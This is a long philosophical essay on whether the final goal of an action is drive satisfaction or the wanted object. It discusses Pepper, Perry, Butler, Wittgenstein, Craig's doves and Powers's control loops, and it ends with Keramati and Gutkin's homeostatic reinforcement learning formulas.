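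Russell conceded that this traveller's false theory about his first desire has given him a second desire, which is real enough to send him round the world. So people do want the things that they wrongly expect to satisfy them, as Perry said. Pepper can accept this too, and treat the wish to travel as a subordinate goal that rests on a false belief, like the wish for a key that turns out to fit a different door.

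Pepper called the structure behind such corrections a "selective system". In his definition, a single source of energy both produces a series of trials and activates whatever rejects some of them and keeps the others. Hunger drives the woman to the drawer, the coat and the window, and also determines which of them was useful. A sieve is not a selective system in this sense, because it sorts gravel but does not produce it.

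Pepper, in *On a Descriptive Theory of Value*, illustrated the idea with the shower he had taken that morning. Anyone watching would have seen a connected series of acts leading up to his turning the knob, unlike the unrelated acts of brushing off a fly, looking at the clock and sneezing. The water was first a little too cold and then a little too hot, and he kept adjusting it until it was right. We can grade water from cold to hot, but nothing on that scale makes one temperature correct. The right temperature depended on the state of his body, and after a hard game of tennis it would have been cooler.

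Suppose his body needed water at 38°C that morning and would have needed it at 30°C after tennis. Water at 34°C would then be four degrees too cold in the morning and four degrees too hot after tennis. The same water would need opposite corrections, so the standard can't be a property of the water.

Shortly before he died in 1972, Pepper applied the same test to the norms people live by in *Some Remarks on Wall's "A Fact Is a Fact Is a Fact"*. He argued that before someone would give up a norm that another person thinks inadequate, they would have to follow it and see whether it led to frustration. It might do so because it was inconsistent or because it rested on a false belief about causes. Pepper thought the norms that people hold as ideas were only shadows of the natural norms that selective systems contain.

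All this makes it plausible that the drive supplies the standard, but it is less clear whether the agent therefore seeks the drive's satisfaction. Consider a merchant who weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He accepts a coin when the pans of his balance are level, but he wants coins of full weight. If he only wanted level pans, he could press on one with his thumb. Hunger may work like the balance, as the way the woman's body checks whether she has eaten.

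Pepper can reply that the merchant can discover his balance is wrong, for example when other people refuse coins he weighed and accepted, and can have it repaired. Nothing within the trip to the larder corrects the hunger like this. If the woman fills up on lettuce and stops being hungry, the act is over and has succeeded by its own standard. She may feel faint by evening, but that starts another act. Satisfaction is therefore the standard for judging everything else in the act, and nothing else in the act can show that this standard was wrong. If that is what makes something a terminal goal, Pepper is right that the final goal is satisfaction.

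This is the best argument for his view, and Perry's obvious answer is that a final standard is different from a final goal. The woman might still want bread even if she can't question her hunger. The merchant doesn't use his thumb, so we know he wants coins. To test the woman the same way, we would have to offer to end her hunger without food.

### Rest, relief and pleasure

Suppose a doctor offers a hungry woman a pill that ends hunger at once and nourishes her as well as a meal would. She may take it gladly if she has a deadline, but if she has been invited to a good dinner, she will probably refuse it and may even go for a walk beforehand to work up an appetite. A person whose final goal was to be free of hunger would have no reason to make herself hungrier.

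People who put the final goal in satisfaction have disagreed since antiquity about whether the good lies in having desires satisfied or in the process of satisfying them. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates compares a temperate man to someone whose jars are sound and full, so that he can leave them alone. Callicles replies that this is the life of a stone, and that pleasure lies in having as much as possible flow in.

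Freud at first avoided choosing between rest and pleasure as the final goal. In 1915 he assumed that a rise in stimulation is unpleasant and a fall pleasant, so that seeking one goal would also bring the other. In *The Economic Problem of Masochism* (1924), he admitted that this could not be right, because some tensions are pleasant and some reductions of tension are unpleasant. Sexual excitement is the clearest case of a pleasant tension, and the woman working up an appetite is a milder one. If pleasure can rise along with tension, "satisfaction" could mean either pleasure or the removal of tension, and these are different goals.

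Russell linked pleasure to the end of a behavior cycle by definition. He called an experience pleasant if it prompts no movement, or only movements that tend to prolong it, and uncomfortable if it prompts movements that tend to end it. A cycle must therefore end in pleasure, because any experience the agent has no tendency to change counts as pleasant. But a woman enjoying her dinner is already acting to prolong an experience while she is still hungry, so it is unclear whether Russell should place the purpose of her act at the first mouthful or the last.

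Tolman's quiescence is a condition of the body, whatever it feels like. Hull went further and gave feelings no part in the explanation at all. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he held that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if a need diminishes soon afterwards. Each such occasion closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the present strength of the habit and its maximum. If the fraction is a tenth and the maximum is 1, the habit has a strength of 0.1 after one occasion, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. The tendency to respond then depends on habit and drive together:

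tendency to respond = strength of habit × strength of drive

Because the two multiply, a well-learned response should disappear when there is no drive at all. (Hull let other needs contribute to the strength of drive, so a rat that was thirsty and not hungry might still do what it had learned to do for food.)

Later writers often cite drive reduction as the scientific form of the satisfaction account, and experimenters have tested it as a theory of learning. But neither the rule for habit nor the formula above includes a term for the animal's goal. Hull described how past reductions of need make a response more likely. His theory resembles the one that McDougall described as pleasure "stamping in" the acts it accompanies, with the reduction of need in place of pleasure. Hull's theory is therefore consistent with the view that the rat wants food.

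Elsewhere Hull did propose a mechanical substitute for foresight. He suggested that fragments of the final response, such as chewing or salivating, begin to occur earlier in the sequence and help guide what the animal does. If these fragments count as anticipating anything, they anticipate eating rather than quiescence.

Pepper's solution relied on his distinction between appetitions and aversions. Aversions end in relief, but he closes chapter 9 by treating pleasure as the goal of appetition. He kept the distinction in *Concept and Quality* (Pepper, 1967), which has one section on the positive aesthetic value of the consummatory act and another on negative aesthetic value and "the art of relief". In *Survival Value* he again described the satisfaction found in a consummatory act as pleasure for its own sake.

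We can see the difference in how people use their time. Pepper observed that purposive behaviour tends towards the shortest path to its goal. A woman with a nail in her shoe would get it out instantly if she could. A hungry woman takes the shortest way to the larder, because getting there is only a means, but she eats slowly when the food is good. This explains how hunger can be an appetition even though it has an aversive side. When she bolts a sandwich because the pangs are distracting her, she is treating hunger as an aversion, like the pain of the nail.

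This solution creates problems, however. If the pleasure of eating is the goal, the woman has been achieving it throughout the meal, and she stops when the food no longer gives her much pleasure. Quiescence then marks the end of her enjoyment, and the argument from where the action stops no longer shows that quiescence is the goal. The argument from mistakes changes too, because dull food that fills her is a complete success if she wants rest but a disappointment if she wants pleasure. Pepper also comes very close to saying that the woman's goal is the eating itself, since the pleasure of a meal is hard to separate from eating it.

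### From what satisfies to what is good

For Pepper, the terminal goal was part of a theory of value. He thought that if a drive makes some acts and objects correct and others incorrect, a psychologist who describes the drive has already described a norm. This step from purpose to value is doubtful. Suppose a poisoner tries a dose that is too weak and uses more the next time. His purpose makes the first dose incorrect and the second correct, and he learns from his error, but this does not show that the second dose was good.

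Satisfying an individual drive was never Pepper's only standard. He thought that a situation several people share is also a selective system, as are institutions, cultures and finally natural selection. When a poisoner acts, for example, the victim, the neighbours and the police are all part of the situation, which rejects the poisoning even though it serves his private purpose. *A Digest of Purposive Values* (1947) already covered this in a section called *Social Value and the Survival Factor*.

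But the same doubt arises at each level. A society may in fact suppress poisoners, but societies have also suppressed heretics. The philosopher Joseph Margolis raised a version of this objection. He distinguished moral values, which override others, from values that bind us only if we accept some norm, and argued that a descriptive theory like Pepper's could provide only the conditional kind. Pepper replied by asking what evidence there was for the overriding kind. He thought that Kant's a priori principles and the supposed moral sense had proved unreliable, and that a theory of value that no facts could confirm had no credible evidence behind it.

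Pepper also offered a factual account of which standard should prevail. He argued that an ethics of satisfaction is appropriate when "social pressure" is low, as in times of prosperity, but that when it is high, a society that ignores the demands of adaptation will disintegrate. This causal claim could be tested. It gives people a reason to put adaptation first, but that reason depends on their wanting their society to survive. Margolis was willing to grant Pepper this kind of conditional value.

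Margolis also complained that selective systems are nothing but feedback systems. Pepper agreed completely, and to avoid implying that thermostats have values, he restricted the word "value" to systems that learn, in people and perhaps in animals. The restriction correctly excludes thermostats, but it needs a justification, since it is not obvious why learning should turn a mere stopping point into something of value. Bedau suspects that we need the notion of value to explain why the woodpecker has a goal and the pendulum does not. If he is right, Pepper can't derive value from purpose without arguing in a circle. Pepper's claim that the hungry woman ultimately seeks satisfaction could still be true, because it does not require satisfaction to be good.

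## The case that the final goal is the object

Perry answered Pepper in 1954, in chapter III of *Realms of Value*. A note to the chapter, *The Object of Interest*, cites *A Digest of Purposive Values* as an able statement of the view he was rejecting, by a philosopher with whom he otherwise largely agreed. Perry held that hunger is an interest in food, "and not an interest in the appeasing of hunger", just as love of peace is an interest in peace and not in the satisfaction of that love. ("Interest" is his word for any attitude for or against something, such as wanting, enjoying or fearing it.)

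Since the hungry woman may find the larder empty, Perry needed an object that her interest could have even if there were no bread.

### The problematic object

Perry started from expectation. Suppose someone sees lightning and expects a clap of thunder. The thunder, if it comes, would have been the same if nobody had expected it. But what the person expects is already definite before any sound arrives, and it stays the same whether or not thunder follows. Perry called such an object "problematic", meaning that it is still an open question whether it will come about. An interest has the same kind of object and adds an attitude for or against it. Two people who hear a rumour of peace talks may expect the same thing, although one is delighted and the other dismayed.

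The object of the woman's trip is therefore the bread as she expects it. If the larder is empty, her interest goes unfulfilled, but it still had an object. The object is also distinct from the stimulus that prompted the trip, such as a smell of baking. Perry complained that experimental psychologists tend to confuse the object with the stimulus because the stimulus is what they can control.

Perry also didn't think this object was a picture in her head. People often can't say what they are thinking of, and we find out from how their words, gestures and behaviour fit together over time. He compared an expectation to a signpost, which points to a town from the start. We can find the town by following the signpost, but not by examining it.

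Perry also required the object to be present throughout the act. Oddly, this means a house loses the value it had from the builder's interest when he finishes it, since it is the object of that interest only while unfinished. The finished house can still have value because somebody wants to live in it. Bread can keep its value after the first bite, because Perry held that enjoying something also involves looking ahead, only less far. We can think of someone enjoying a meal as still expecting the next mouthful.

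The problematic object explains failure and error well, but it doesn't rule out Pepper's view, because a person can also expect and favour the end of her hunger. Perry comes close to saying this when he describes hunger late in the chapter. In his description, the organism feels its deficiency as distress, food acquires "the promise of relief", and the organism seeks relief and acts for the sake of getting food. He needed separate arguments to show that relief is not the real object.

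### The regress of fulfilments

Suppose that every interest is an interest in its own fulfilment. We can then ask what would fulfil the woman's interest:

1. An interest reaches fulfilment when its object comes about.
2. The object of her interest is the fulfilment of that same interest.
3. So her interest reaches fulfilment when it reaches fulfilment.

This is true, but it doesn't specify bread or anything else she could look for, just as a shopping list whose only entry is "everything on this list" doesn't specify anything to buy.

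We could try giving her a second interest, directed at fulfilling the first. But if every interest aims at its own fulfilment, we would need a third interest to explain the second, and so on without end. Perry concluded that fulfilment presupposes an interest in something other than fulfilment, and in the case of hunger he thought this was plainly food.

Pepper has a good reply, because his theory concerns drives. A physiologist can describe the condition in which hunger stops without mentioning what anyone wants. A drive can therefore stop at a condition without the agent having a second desire for that condition. Similarly, the float valve in a cistern closes when the water reaches a certain level, without a second valve to monitor the first. If hunger works the same way, the regress never starts.

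But the valve doesn't have a goal. If the woman has no desire for her hunger to end, we have explained why she stops eating but not whether ending her hunger was her goal. Perry made a similar point about motives. The psychologist Karl Lashley had listed "chemical activation" among the processes involved in motivation, and reported that testosterone injections restore sexual activity in castrated male animals. Perry asked whether the hormone is therefore one of the animal's motives, and whether a vitamin that contributes to everything the body does is a universal motive. He thought both were causes of action, not purposes.

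Pepper could answer that a drive, unlike a vitamin, also sets a standard for correcting mistakes. But the merchant's balance sets such a standard too, even though level pans are not what the merchant wants.

Pepper could also say that the woman does want her hunger to end. This doesn't lead to a regress either, because her hunger is different from her desire to be rid of it. Someone with a headache wants it to stop, and nobody thinks this requires an endless series of desires. On this version, the satisfaction account is still about goals, but it becomes an ordinary claim about what people want. It could be true of someone with a headache even if it is false of most people who want dinner.

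The claim is also harder to extend beyond bodily drives. As with the father looking for his daughter, it is hard to describe the state in which a love of peace is satisfied without mentioning peace or the belief that peace has come.

### Can a goal come after the act?

Perry's other argument, in which he cites Pepper, is about time. He directed it at the view that the object is "quiescence" or "achievement". A goal has to guide an act while the act is going on, but quiescence exists only once the act is over. An observer who says that an animal searched until its hunger stopped is reporting afterwards what led to what. Perry thought that the words "goal" and "purpose" apply only while the agent is still unsettled.

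The man who plays chess until he is tired shows that "until" need not refer to a purpose.

This argument against Pepper rules out too much. The woman has eaten the bread only at the end of the act, so if quiescence comes too late to be the goal, so does eaten bread. Perry avoids the problem by saying that the object is the bread she expects, but Pepper can equally say that it is the quiescence she expects. We then have to find out which of the two she expects, and we can't do that from facts about time.

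Pepper doesn't need expectation either. The woman is hungry from the start, and her hunger has definite conditions of satisfaction before anything meets them. Similarly, a lock's shape determines which keys will open it before anyone brings one. Hunger also meets Perry's demand for something present throughout the act, arguably better than the thought of bread does. She may not be thinking of bread while she struggles with the window, and if she finds cheese instead, she gives up on bread but is still hungry.

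Perry answered that this describes a simpler kind of behaviour. A plant grows towards the sun because sunlight makes it do so. A sun worshipper has an idea of the sun and does what he believes will win its help. He can be wrong about what the sun will do for him, or mistake something else for the sun, whereas the plant has no beliefs to be wrong about. Perry thought hunger without cognition is like the plant's growth. He would let people call its resting point an "end", and even speak of "quasi-interests", as long as they kept the distinction clear.

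So he could accept Pepper's description of a newborn baby or a very simple animal. They would still disagree about a grown woman, who has both a drive and expectations about bread. The argument from time shows that *actual* quiescence can't guide her, and Pepper can concede this. But the argument gives no reason to think that expectations replace the drive as the source of her goal.

### Butler's stone

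Pepper eventually treated pleasure as the goal of appetition, a view open to an older argument from Joseph Butler. Butler's *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections such as hunger, ambition and revenge. Self-love seeks external things only as means to happiness, but particular affections "rest in the external things themselves."

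Butler compared eating food with swallowing a stone. We enjoy the food more, and he thought this could only be because we already had an appetite for food and none for stones. Since the pleasure depends on the appetite, the appetite must be for the food and not for the pleasure. He concluded that if self-love, the desire for our own happiness, drove out all our other affections, we would have nothing left to enjoy, because happiness comes from gratifying those particular affections.

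Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, states the premise more carefully. For *some* external things, the pleasure comes because we fulfil an earlier desire for the thing, and it couldn't come otherwise. The claim doesn't cover all external things, since a cool breeze can please a person who hadn't been wanting one.

Elliott Sober (1992) objected that this premise concerns what people want, whereas hedonism is a theory about why they want it. He and the biologist David Sloan Wilson developed the objection in *Unto Others* (1998) by setting out a possible order of causes:

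desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler may be right that the woman's pleasure in eating bread depends on a prior desire for bread. But a desire for pleasure could still have caused that desire, in which case she really wants bread, but only as a means, as she wants the key.

The Scottish judge Lord Kames would have denied that she could expect pleasure from bread before she wanted it, if the pleasure depends on wanting it. He argued in 1751 that when he thought of doing a kind deed, the prospect of gratification arose from his desire to do it, so it couldn't have produced that desire. Tilley replies that people can expect pleasure from something they don't yet want, perhaps because a friend recommends it or because it resembles things they have enjoyed.

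Suppose a woman doesn't care whether she wins at cards. A friend tells her that the game is fun only for people who want to win, so she lets herself get caught up in it, wins, and is delighted. Her delight depended on wanting to win, but she came to want to win because she expected to enjoy the game. Sober and Wilson's order of causes is therefore possible, and Butler's argument doesn't refute hedonism.

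In most cases, an agent probably wants an object before it wants the pleasure of getting it. A newborn baby feeds before it can have learned that feeding is pleasant. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick described hunger as a direct impulse to eat food, with desire for the pleasure of eating as a secondary desire that often accompanies hunger but can be absent. Sober and Wilson also rejected psychological hedonism. They argued that natural selection would probably have given parents a direct concern for their children, because parents who helped them only for pleasure would be less reliable.

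Some hedonists might say that the desire for bread *is* a desire for the pleasure of eating it. Tilley points out that Butler can't refute them without begging the question, since his premise takes for granted that there are desires for things like food. But Tilley thinks the premise, if true, still blocks a tempting inference to hedonism, from the fact that getting what we want usually pleases us to the conclusion that we wanted the pleasure. If Butler is right, getting the bread would please us even if we had wanted only the bread, because the pleasure comes from getting what we want.

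Pleasure can also come before a desire without being its object. G. E. Moore gives an example in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he asks how pleasure and desire are connected. The idea of drinking a glass of port gives him pleasure, and this pleasure helps to make him want the port. He already has the pleasure of the idea, but he doesn't yet have the port he wants.

Butler's argument has less force against Pepper than against an ordinary hedonist. The man who thought he wanted salted nuts had no desire for water, but water relieved him because he was thirsty. If he also enjoyed the water, his pleasure depended on his thirst, not on a desire for water. Something must explain why food pleases us and stones do not, but it may be a drive with no particular object until we learn what satisfies it.

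### The punch and the apple

Wittgenstein objected that Russell confused what ends a desire with what the desire is for. In *Philosophical Remarks*, he gives the example of a man who wants an apple but loses his appetite when someone punches him. A theory like Russell's implies that the man had wanted the punch.

Russell should have anticipated this objection. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had used almost the same argument in 1913 against the American philosopher William James, who explained knowledge by what an idea leads to. Russell imagined going to look for his dog in the next street and accidentally falling into a coal-cellar where the dog had fallen too. His idea of the dog had led him to it, but he hadn't known where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else. The fall still ends the search, so Russell's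 later theory would imply that he wanted to fall into the cellar.

One repair is to distinguish a desire's satisfaction from its merely stopping. Baumann (2020), in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, suggests that a desire is satisfied only when the agent feels pleasure or relief as a result of behaviour that the original discomfort caused. This condition excludes a punch from a stranger and a falling branch that happens to scratch someone's itchy elbow. Tolman's requirement that an act released by the drive must remove whatever aroused it has much the same effect.

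But an agent's behaviour can lead from discomfort to relief in the wrong way. Suppose hunger makes a man so irritable that he insults a stranger, who punches him in the stomach, and the punch takes away his appetite. Hunger caused the behaviour that ended it, and he may even be relieved that the pangs have gone. Still, it seems wrong to say that he got what he wanted. The natural explanation is that he didn't insult the stranger in order to lose his appetite, but this relies on the idea of a purpose, which the theory was supposed to define.

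Russell says in his own definition that behaviour *tends* to cause its result, so perhaps its usual result is what matters. People who look for apples seldom end up with a punch. Griffin objects that we would first have to identify which behaviour counts as looking for apples, and Russell wanted to identify it by its results. Also, some people usually fail. A police force that rarely catches criminals would, on this theory, be trying to let them escape. Someone who always sets out to do 75 push-ups and gives up at 50 would have wanted to do 50. Nobody has ever built a perpetual motion machine, so efforts to build one have no tendency to bring about what the builders wanted.

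Russell's exceptions for interruptions don't help either. In one of Griffin's examples, a man goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple. We would say he gave up one goal and adopted another. But his movements are the same as those of a man who wanted an apple from the start, so we can tell them apart only if we already know what each man wanted.

This last case is less of a problem for Pepper than for Russell, because Pepper can say that both men were trying to satisfy their hunger. But he leaves out the disappointment the first man may feel. Hunger alone doesn't explain it, since an apple may end his hunger just as well.

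Griffin and Wittgenstein both give reasons to doubt that the feelings that set off the two searches explain the difference. Griffin finds it incredible that a man who wants a banana feels a different kind of discomfort from one who wants an apple. Wittgenstein objected that if "wanting an apple" and "wanting a banana" were names for two feelings, learning what one phrase meant wouldn't help us understand the other. But anyone who understands "wanting an apple" and knows what a banana is can also understand "wanting a banana".

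Adding a mental image of the result doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a burglar pictures a policeman, then hides in the shadows, puts on a disguise and drives through red lights until a real policeman catches him. The image sets off his behaviour and the thing he pictured ends it, but he doesn't want to be caught. Perry's theory can deal with this example because it requires the agent to be for or against the outcome as well as expect it.

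Pepper's best defence appeals to learning. A man who loses his appetite because he was punched doesn't seek another punch when he is next hungry. Russell similarly said that an animal that falls off a cliff and then lies still tends not to repeat the experience if it survives. Griffin answers that some goals, such as being the first person to climb a mountain, can't be repeated, so wanting a result can't require a tendency to repeat the act that produced it. Pepper could reply that the climber would have varied and corrected her attempts if they had failed.

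However, learning doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because punches hurt, which gives the man an obvious reason to avoid them. The fair comparison is with the doctor's pill, which ends hunger painlessly. If people would accept the pill as readily as a meal, the satisfaction account can explain the punch as a bad means to a real goal.

Wittgenstein wouldn't have thought this comparison settled what someone had wanted. He observed in the *Blue Book* that a person can wish for an apple and find that a pear satisfies him, and that a wish can come true without relieving the tension. On the object account, then, the man with the salted nuts wanted nuts and got them, but his body needed water. When he says afterwards that nuts weren't what he wanted, he means that they didn't help.

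### Outcomes the agent never hears about

The object account now usually takes the form of a claim about propositions, the things that a sentence beginning with "that" can express:

A desire that *p* is fulfilled if and only if *p*.

An absent mother's desire that her son eat is fulfilled if and only if he eats. Many desires seem to be for things rather than propositions, but Baumann argues that we have to say more before we know what the person wants. Someone who wants a drink may want to quench his thirst, pour it over somebody's head or please the barkeeper.

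On this view, what a person wants can be quite specific. She may want a slice of the cake on the left without wanting a slice of the last cake the chef baked yesterday, because she doesn't know they are the same cake. A description of her body and movements doesn't capture this difference. The view also makes sense of reasoning about means. If she wants to get to the city centre quickly and believes the train is the best way, it is rational for her to want to take the train. Finally, the view allows for desires that lead to no action, such as a wish to reach Paris in ten minutes from the other side of the world.

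Whether the final goal is the object or the satisfaction of a drive matters most when people don't know how things have turned out. For example, a woman might send money abroad for her brother's operation and worry about him until she hears news.

| What happens | What she hears | Is her desire fulfilled? | Does her worry end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has the operation | That he has had it | Yes | Yes |
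| He has the operation | Nothing | Yes | No |
| He doesn't have it | That he has had it | No | Yes |
| He doesn't have it | That he hasn't had it | No | No |

The accounts differ on the middle two rows. If her final goal is for her worry to end, it is achieved when the letter is false but not when the letter is lost. If her final goal is for her brother to have the operation, it is achieved when the letter is lost but not when the letter is false. Perry described a case like the third row when he wrote that people who love peace might end up "resting in an illusion of peace".

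Butler found two kinds of gratification in such cases. Love of our neighbour, as a natural affection, is gratified only when we achieve the good we are trying to do, but as a virtuous principle it is gratified by the awareness of having tried. The woman could therefore get some satisfaction from sending the money whatever happened to it, but this doesn't make that satisfaction her reason for sending it.

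To find out what she is after, we could offer her a cheaper way to stop worrying. A friend will write her convincing letters about her brother's recovery, and a doctor will make her forget the arrangement. She would have peace of mind and keep most of the money. If she refuses because it would do nothing for her brother, this is good evidence that she wants more than peace of mind. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, turns a whole life into this kind of offer.)

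A defender of the satisfaction account could say that she refuses because the offer distresses her, and refusing is the quickest way to feel better. That may be part of the explanation. But the offer distresses her because she cares about her brother's health, so we have to mention his health to explain her distress. Sober's objection to Butler still applies, since her concern for her brother could in principle have grown out of a desire to feel good. But that desire would somehow have led her to turn down the more reliable way of feeling good.

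The propositional view doesn't by itself show that the object is the *terminal* goal. The formula applies equally to subordinate goals, since a desire to find the key is fulfilled if and only if the person finds it. It also lets *p* be anything the person can represent, including that she is no longer hungry. Baumann notes that someone may want a sandwich partly because it will satisfy that very desire. This doesn't bring back Perry's regress, because the sandwich gives the desire some content of its own, just as "bread" does for a shopping list that says "bread, and everything else on this list".

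Baumann also tries to reconcile the two sides. Because it sounds paradoxical to say "I want to eat an apple, but that won't satisfy me in any way," he concludes that when rational people believe they want something, they also believe that getting it would be satisfying. This is plausible for apples, but a dying man can want his grandchildren to have happy lives and know that he won't be there to feel satisfied. We could call the outcome "satisfying" because he thinks it worth choosing, but then the word no longer refers to anything that happens to him.

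The formula also leaves open whether fulfilment is good for the person. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what may be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to be cured. Much later, unknown to Parfit, the stranger is cured. Parfit's desire is fulfilled, but he finds it implausible that this makes his own life go better. The example counts against the view that fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it, but not against the object account of goals, since Parfit wanted the stranger to recover, not his own life to improve.

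## The case that the final goal is an activity or a regulated state

The woman who walks to work up an appetite is a problem for Perry as well as Pepper, because she could have had the bread without the walk. She seems to want to eat with a good appetite, which is an activity rather than an object.

Another answer, from engineering, is that her final goal might be a quantity in her body, such as her blood sugar level, that her behaviour keeps close to a fixed value. Hunger would then be a sign that the level had dropped, and bread would be one way to raise it.

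### Eating, climbing and walking

Perry called a consummatory act a "dealing" and used "occasion" for the thing the act needs. Eating is a dealing, and food is its occasion. In *The Object of Interest*, he used the distinction to explain how people can want the same thing in different ways. One person may want food to eat, while another wants to paint, hoard or sell it. Almost anything may also serve as the occasion for a single dealing, as when a man who wants a fight will fight anybody who puts up his fists.

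Perry's best example is a climber who sets out to climb a particular mountain. He gradually becomes interested in climbing for its own sake and spends his holidays looking for any mountain he can climb. We could tell the two interests apart by closing the mountain he planned to climb. Early on he would go home disappointed, but later he would drive to another one.

Perry thought that even when an activity such as climbing seems to have replaced its occasion, the mountain, as a person's goal, the occasion is usually still the object. If someone walks somewhere for the sake of the walk, he said, the object is a class of destinations, any of which will do if getting there involves walking. He reasoned that what a person does with the occasion shows what kind of interest they take in it, while the value belongs to the occasion itself. For example, food is good to eat and a painting is beautiful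 to look at, but looking at the painting isn't beautiful.

This is a fair point about how we praise things, but it doesn't show what the walker wants. He may go round the park and end up back home. He may also turn back halfway to the next village because he has walked enough, without feeling that he has failed. He values a destination only because it gets him a walk, much as the hungry woman values the key only because it gets her bread. Perry's analysis fits the climber better, since most climbers want mountains as well as climbing and would not accept a stair machine in a gym instead.

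Perry did accept that a dealing can become the object. The climber may notice his lungs expanding and his muscles tingling, and try to prolong this awareness. The awareness is then a new dealing, and the climbing is its occasion. So an activity can be a terminal goal on Perry's theory, but only when the agent takes a further interest in it. That seems too strict, because a child absorbed in a game plays for the sake of playing without attending to her own playing.

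Activities are unusual goals because an agent can achieve them before they end. Aristotle pointed out in the *Metaphysics* (IX.6) that someone building a house has not yet built it, whereas someone seeing something has already seen it. If a woman who is eating wants a full stomach, she has to wait for it, but if she wants to eat, she has been getting what she wants since the first mouthful. The moment she stops is therefore poor evidence about her goal.

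### Craig's doves

The American psychologist Wallace Craig, who studied pigeons and doves, established the consummatory act as a concept in the study of animal behaviour. His most important paper, according to the biographical entry *Craig, Wallace*, was *Appetites and Aversions as Constituents of Instincts* (1918). There he defined an appetite as a state of agitation that lasts as long as a certain stimulus is absent. When the animal receives the stimulus, it responds with a consummatory reaction and then comes to relative rest.

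By this definition, the goal of an appetite could be the stimulus, the reaction or the state of rest that follows. Craig's description of a young male dove that had never had a nest helps to separate them. The dove first called from a bare perch in the nest-calling posture, with its head down and its body tilted forward. It seemed dissatisfied and tried one corner after another. When Craig put a nest in the cage, the dove did not recognise it, but sooner or later it tried calling there too. It then called far more intensely than before, turning about in the hollow and feeling the straw, and it stopped searching.

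The object account does not easily explain this behaviour, because the dove apparently had no idea of a nest to guide it. Rest is also unlikely to be the final goal, since the bird became more active when it found what it needed. The dove seems to have been looking for a place to fully perform an activity it had already partly begun. But we can also describe the behaviour as a search for certain sensations, such as straw against the breast, which happen to accompany nest-calling. Craig's term "appeted stimulus" suggests that he would have described it this way.

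The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who built on Craig's work, reported that a starling he had raised by hand seemed to follow an insect with its eyes, flew up, snapped, returned to its perch and went through the motions of killing its prey. As far as he could see, there was no insect. If he was right, a starling can go through the motions of catching and killing prey when there is none. But an animal can do something without seeking to do it, as when a person sneezes, so this doesn't show that the starling was seeking to perform the act.

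Human beings may have appetites for activity too. *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* proposes that movement is a primary drive, like hunger. The proposed criteria for such a drive include tension when the need goes unmet, rapid relief when it is met, and a point at which the person has had enough. Someone who can't keep her legs still after a day at a desk might fit this description.

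However, a drive of this kind revives the dispute between Perry and Pepper, with walking in place of bread. Pepper could say that the walker walks to end her restlessness. The equivalent of the doctor's pill would be a harmless drug that made her content to sit still. She might take it on a long flight but refuse it on a fine evening at home.

### A value held at a set level

The second alternative starts from devices like thermostats. In *Terminology of purposive behavior*, the American control theorist William Powers (1993) wrote that "goal", "intention", "wish" and similar words all refer to a reference level, which specifies an outcome before it occurs. The words differ mainly in how confident we are of success and what else we want to mention. Powers described the reference level as "that for the sake of which", the traditional phrase for a final goal.

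A reference level works as part of a loop:

1. The system has a reference level, r.
2. It perceives the present value of some quantity, p.
3. It subtracts one from the other to get the error, r − p.
4. The error produces an action that changes the world, and with it p, so that the error shrinks.

Pepper's morning shower was a loop of this kind. Suppose r is 38°C, the water would be 10°C if he left the knob alone, and he turns the knob enough to add 99 degrees for every degree of error. The temperature then settles where p = 10 + 99 × (38 − p), which is about 37.7°C. If the supply becomes five degrees colder, he turns the knob enough to add almost five more degrees, and the shower cools by only 0.05 degrees.

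This suggests that a third way to identify a purpose, besides persistence and learning, is to disturb something and see whether the agent corrects it. In Powers's example, a standing man who is gently pushed tightens the right muscles to stay upright, so standing is something he controls. The shadow he casts on the grass is only a side effect, because he would do nothing if a cloud removed it.

A reference level, like Pepper's conditions of satisfaction, exists from the start of the act, so Perry's objection that quiescence comes too late does not apply to it.

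In Powers's full theory, the loops form a hierarchy, and a higher loop acts by setting the reference levels of lower ones. Powers imagined a man looking under magazines, feeling in trouser pockets and lifting chair cushions. Asked what he is doing, the man might truthfully say that he is getting a haircut, because he needs his car keys to drive to the barber. Similarly, the hungry woman's error in blood sugar might set a reference level for eating, which sets one for having the key in her hand, which sets others for the position and muscle tension of her arm.

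On this view, a subordinate goal is a reference level that a higher loop sets, and a terminal goal is one that no other loop sets. As in the earlier account of derived value, the subordinate goals disappear once the woman is no longer hungry. But loops can also conflict in a way that the formula for derived value does not describe. If two equally strong loops control the same hand, one with a reference level of 0 centimetres from a hot loaf and the other with a reference level of 10, the hand will hover at 5 and neither loop will reach its reference level.

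However, a loop can't easily weigh chances as the formula does. The woman can learn from an error in her blood sugar that something is wrong, but not whether to try the drawer or the window. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), Powers added a process that changes the loops more or less at random when certain inherited bodily standards remain unmet, and stops when the error falls. This process gives the system docility, which a thermostat lacks, but finding a key this way would be slow.

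### Reward as a fall in drive

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, offers a better way to choose among actions. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to larger rewards over time. The designer usually decides what earns a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014) wanted to derive rewards from the body's needs instead.

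Keramati and Gutkin wanted partly to avoid circularity. Animals are supposed to seek reward, but psychologists have sometimes defined reward as whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin begin instead with physiological stability, which we can observe without knowing what the animal wants. Perry had much the same objection, that of circularity, to an interest in its own fulfilment.

They describe the state of the body by a list of quantities, h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each has a set point, h₁*, h₂* and so on. "Drive" in their theory is a number that measures how far the whole state is from the set points:

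D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the state from H to H + K, its reward is the fall in drive:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

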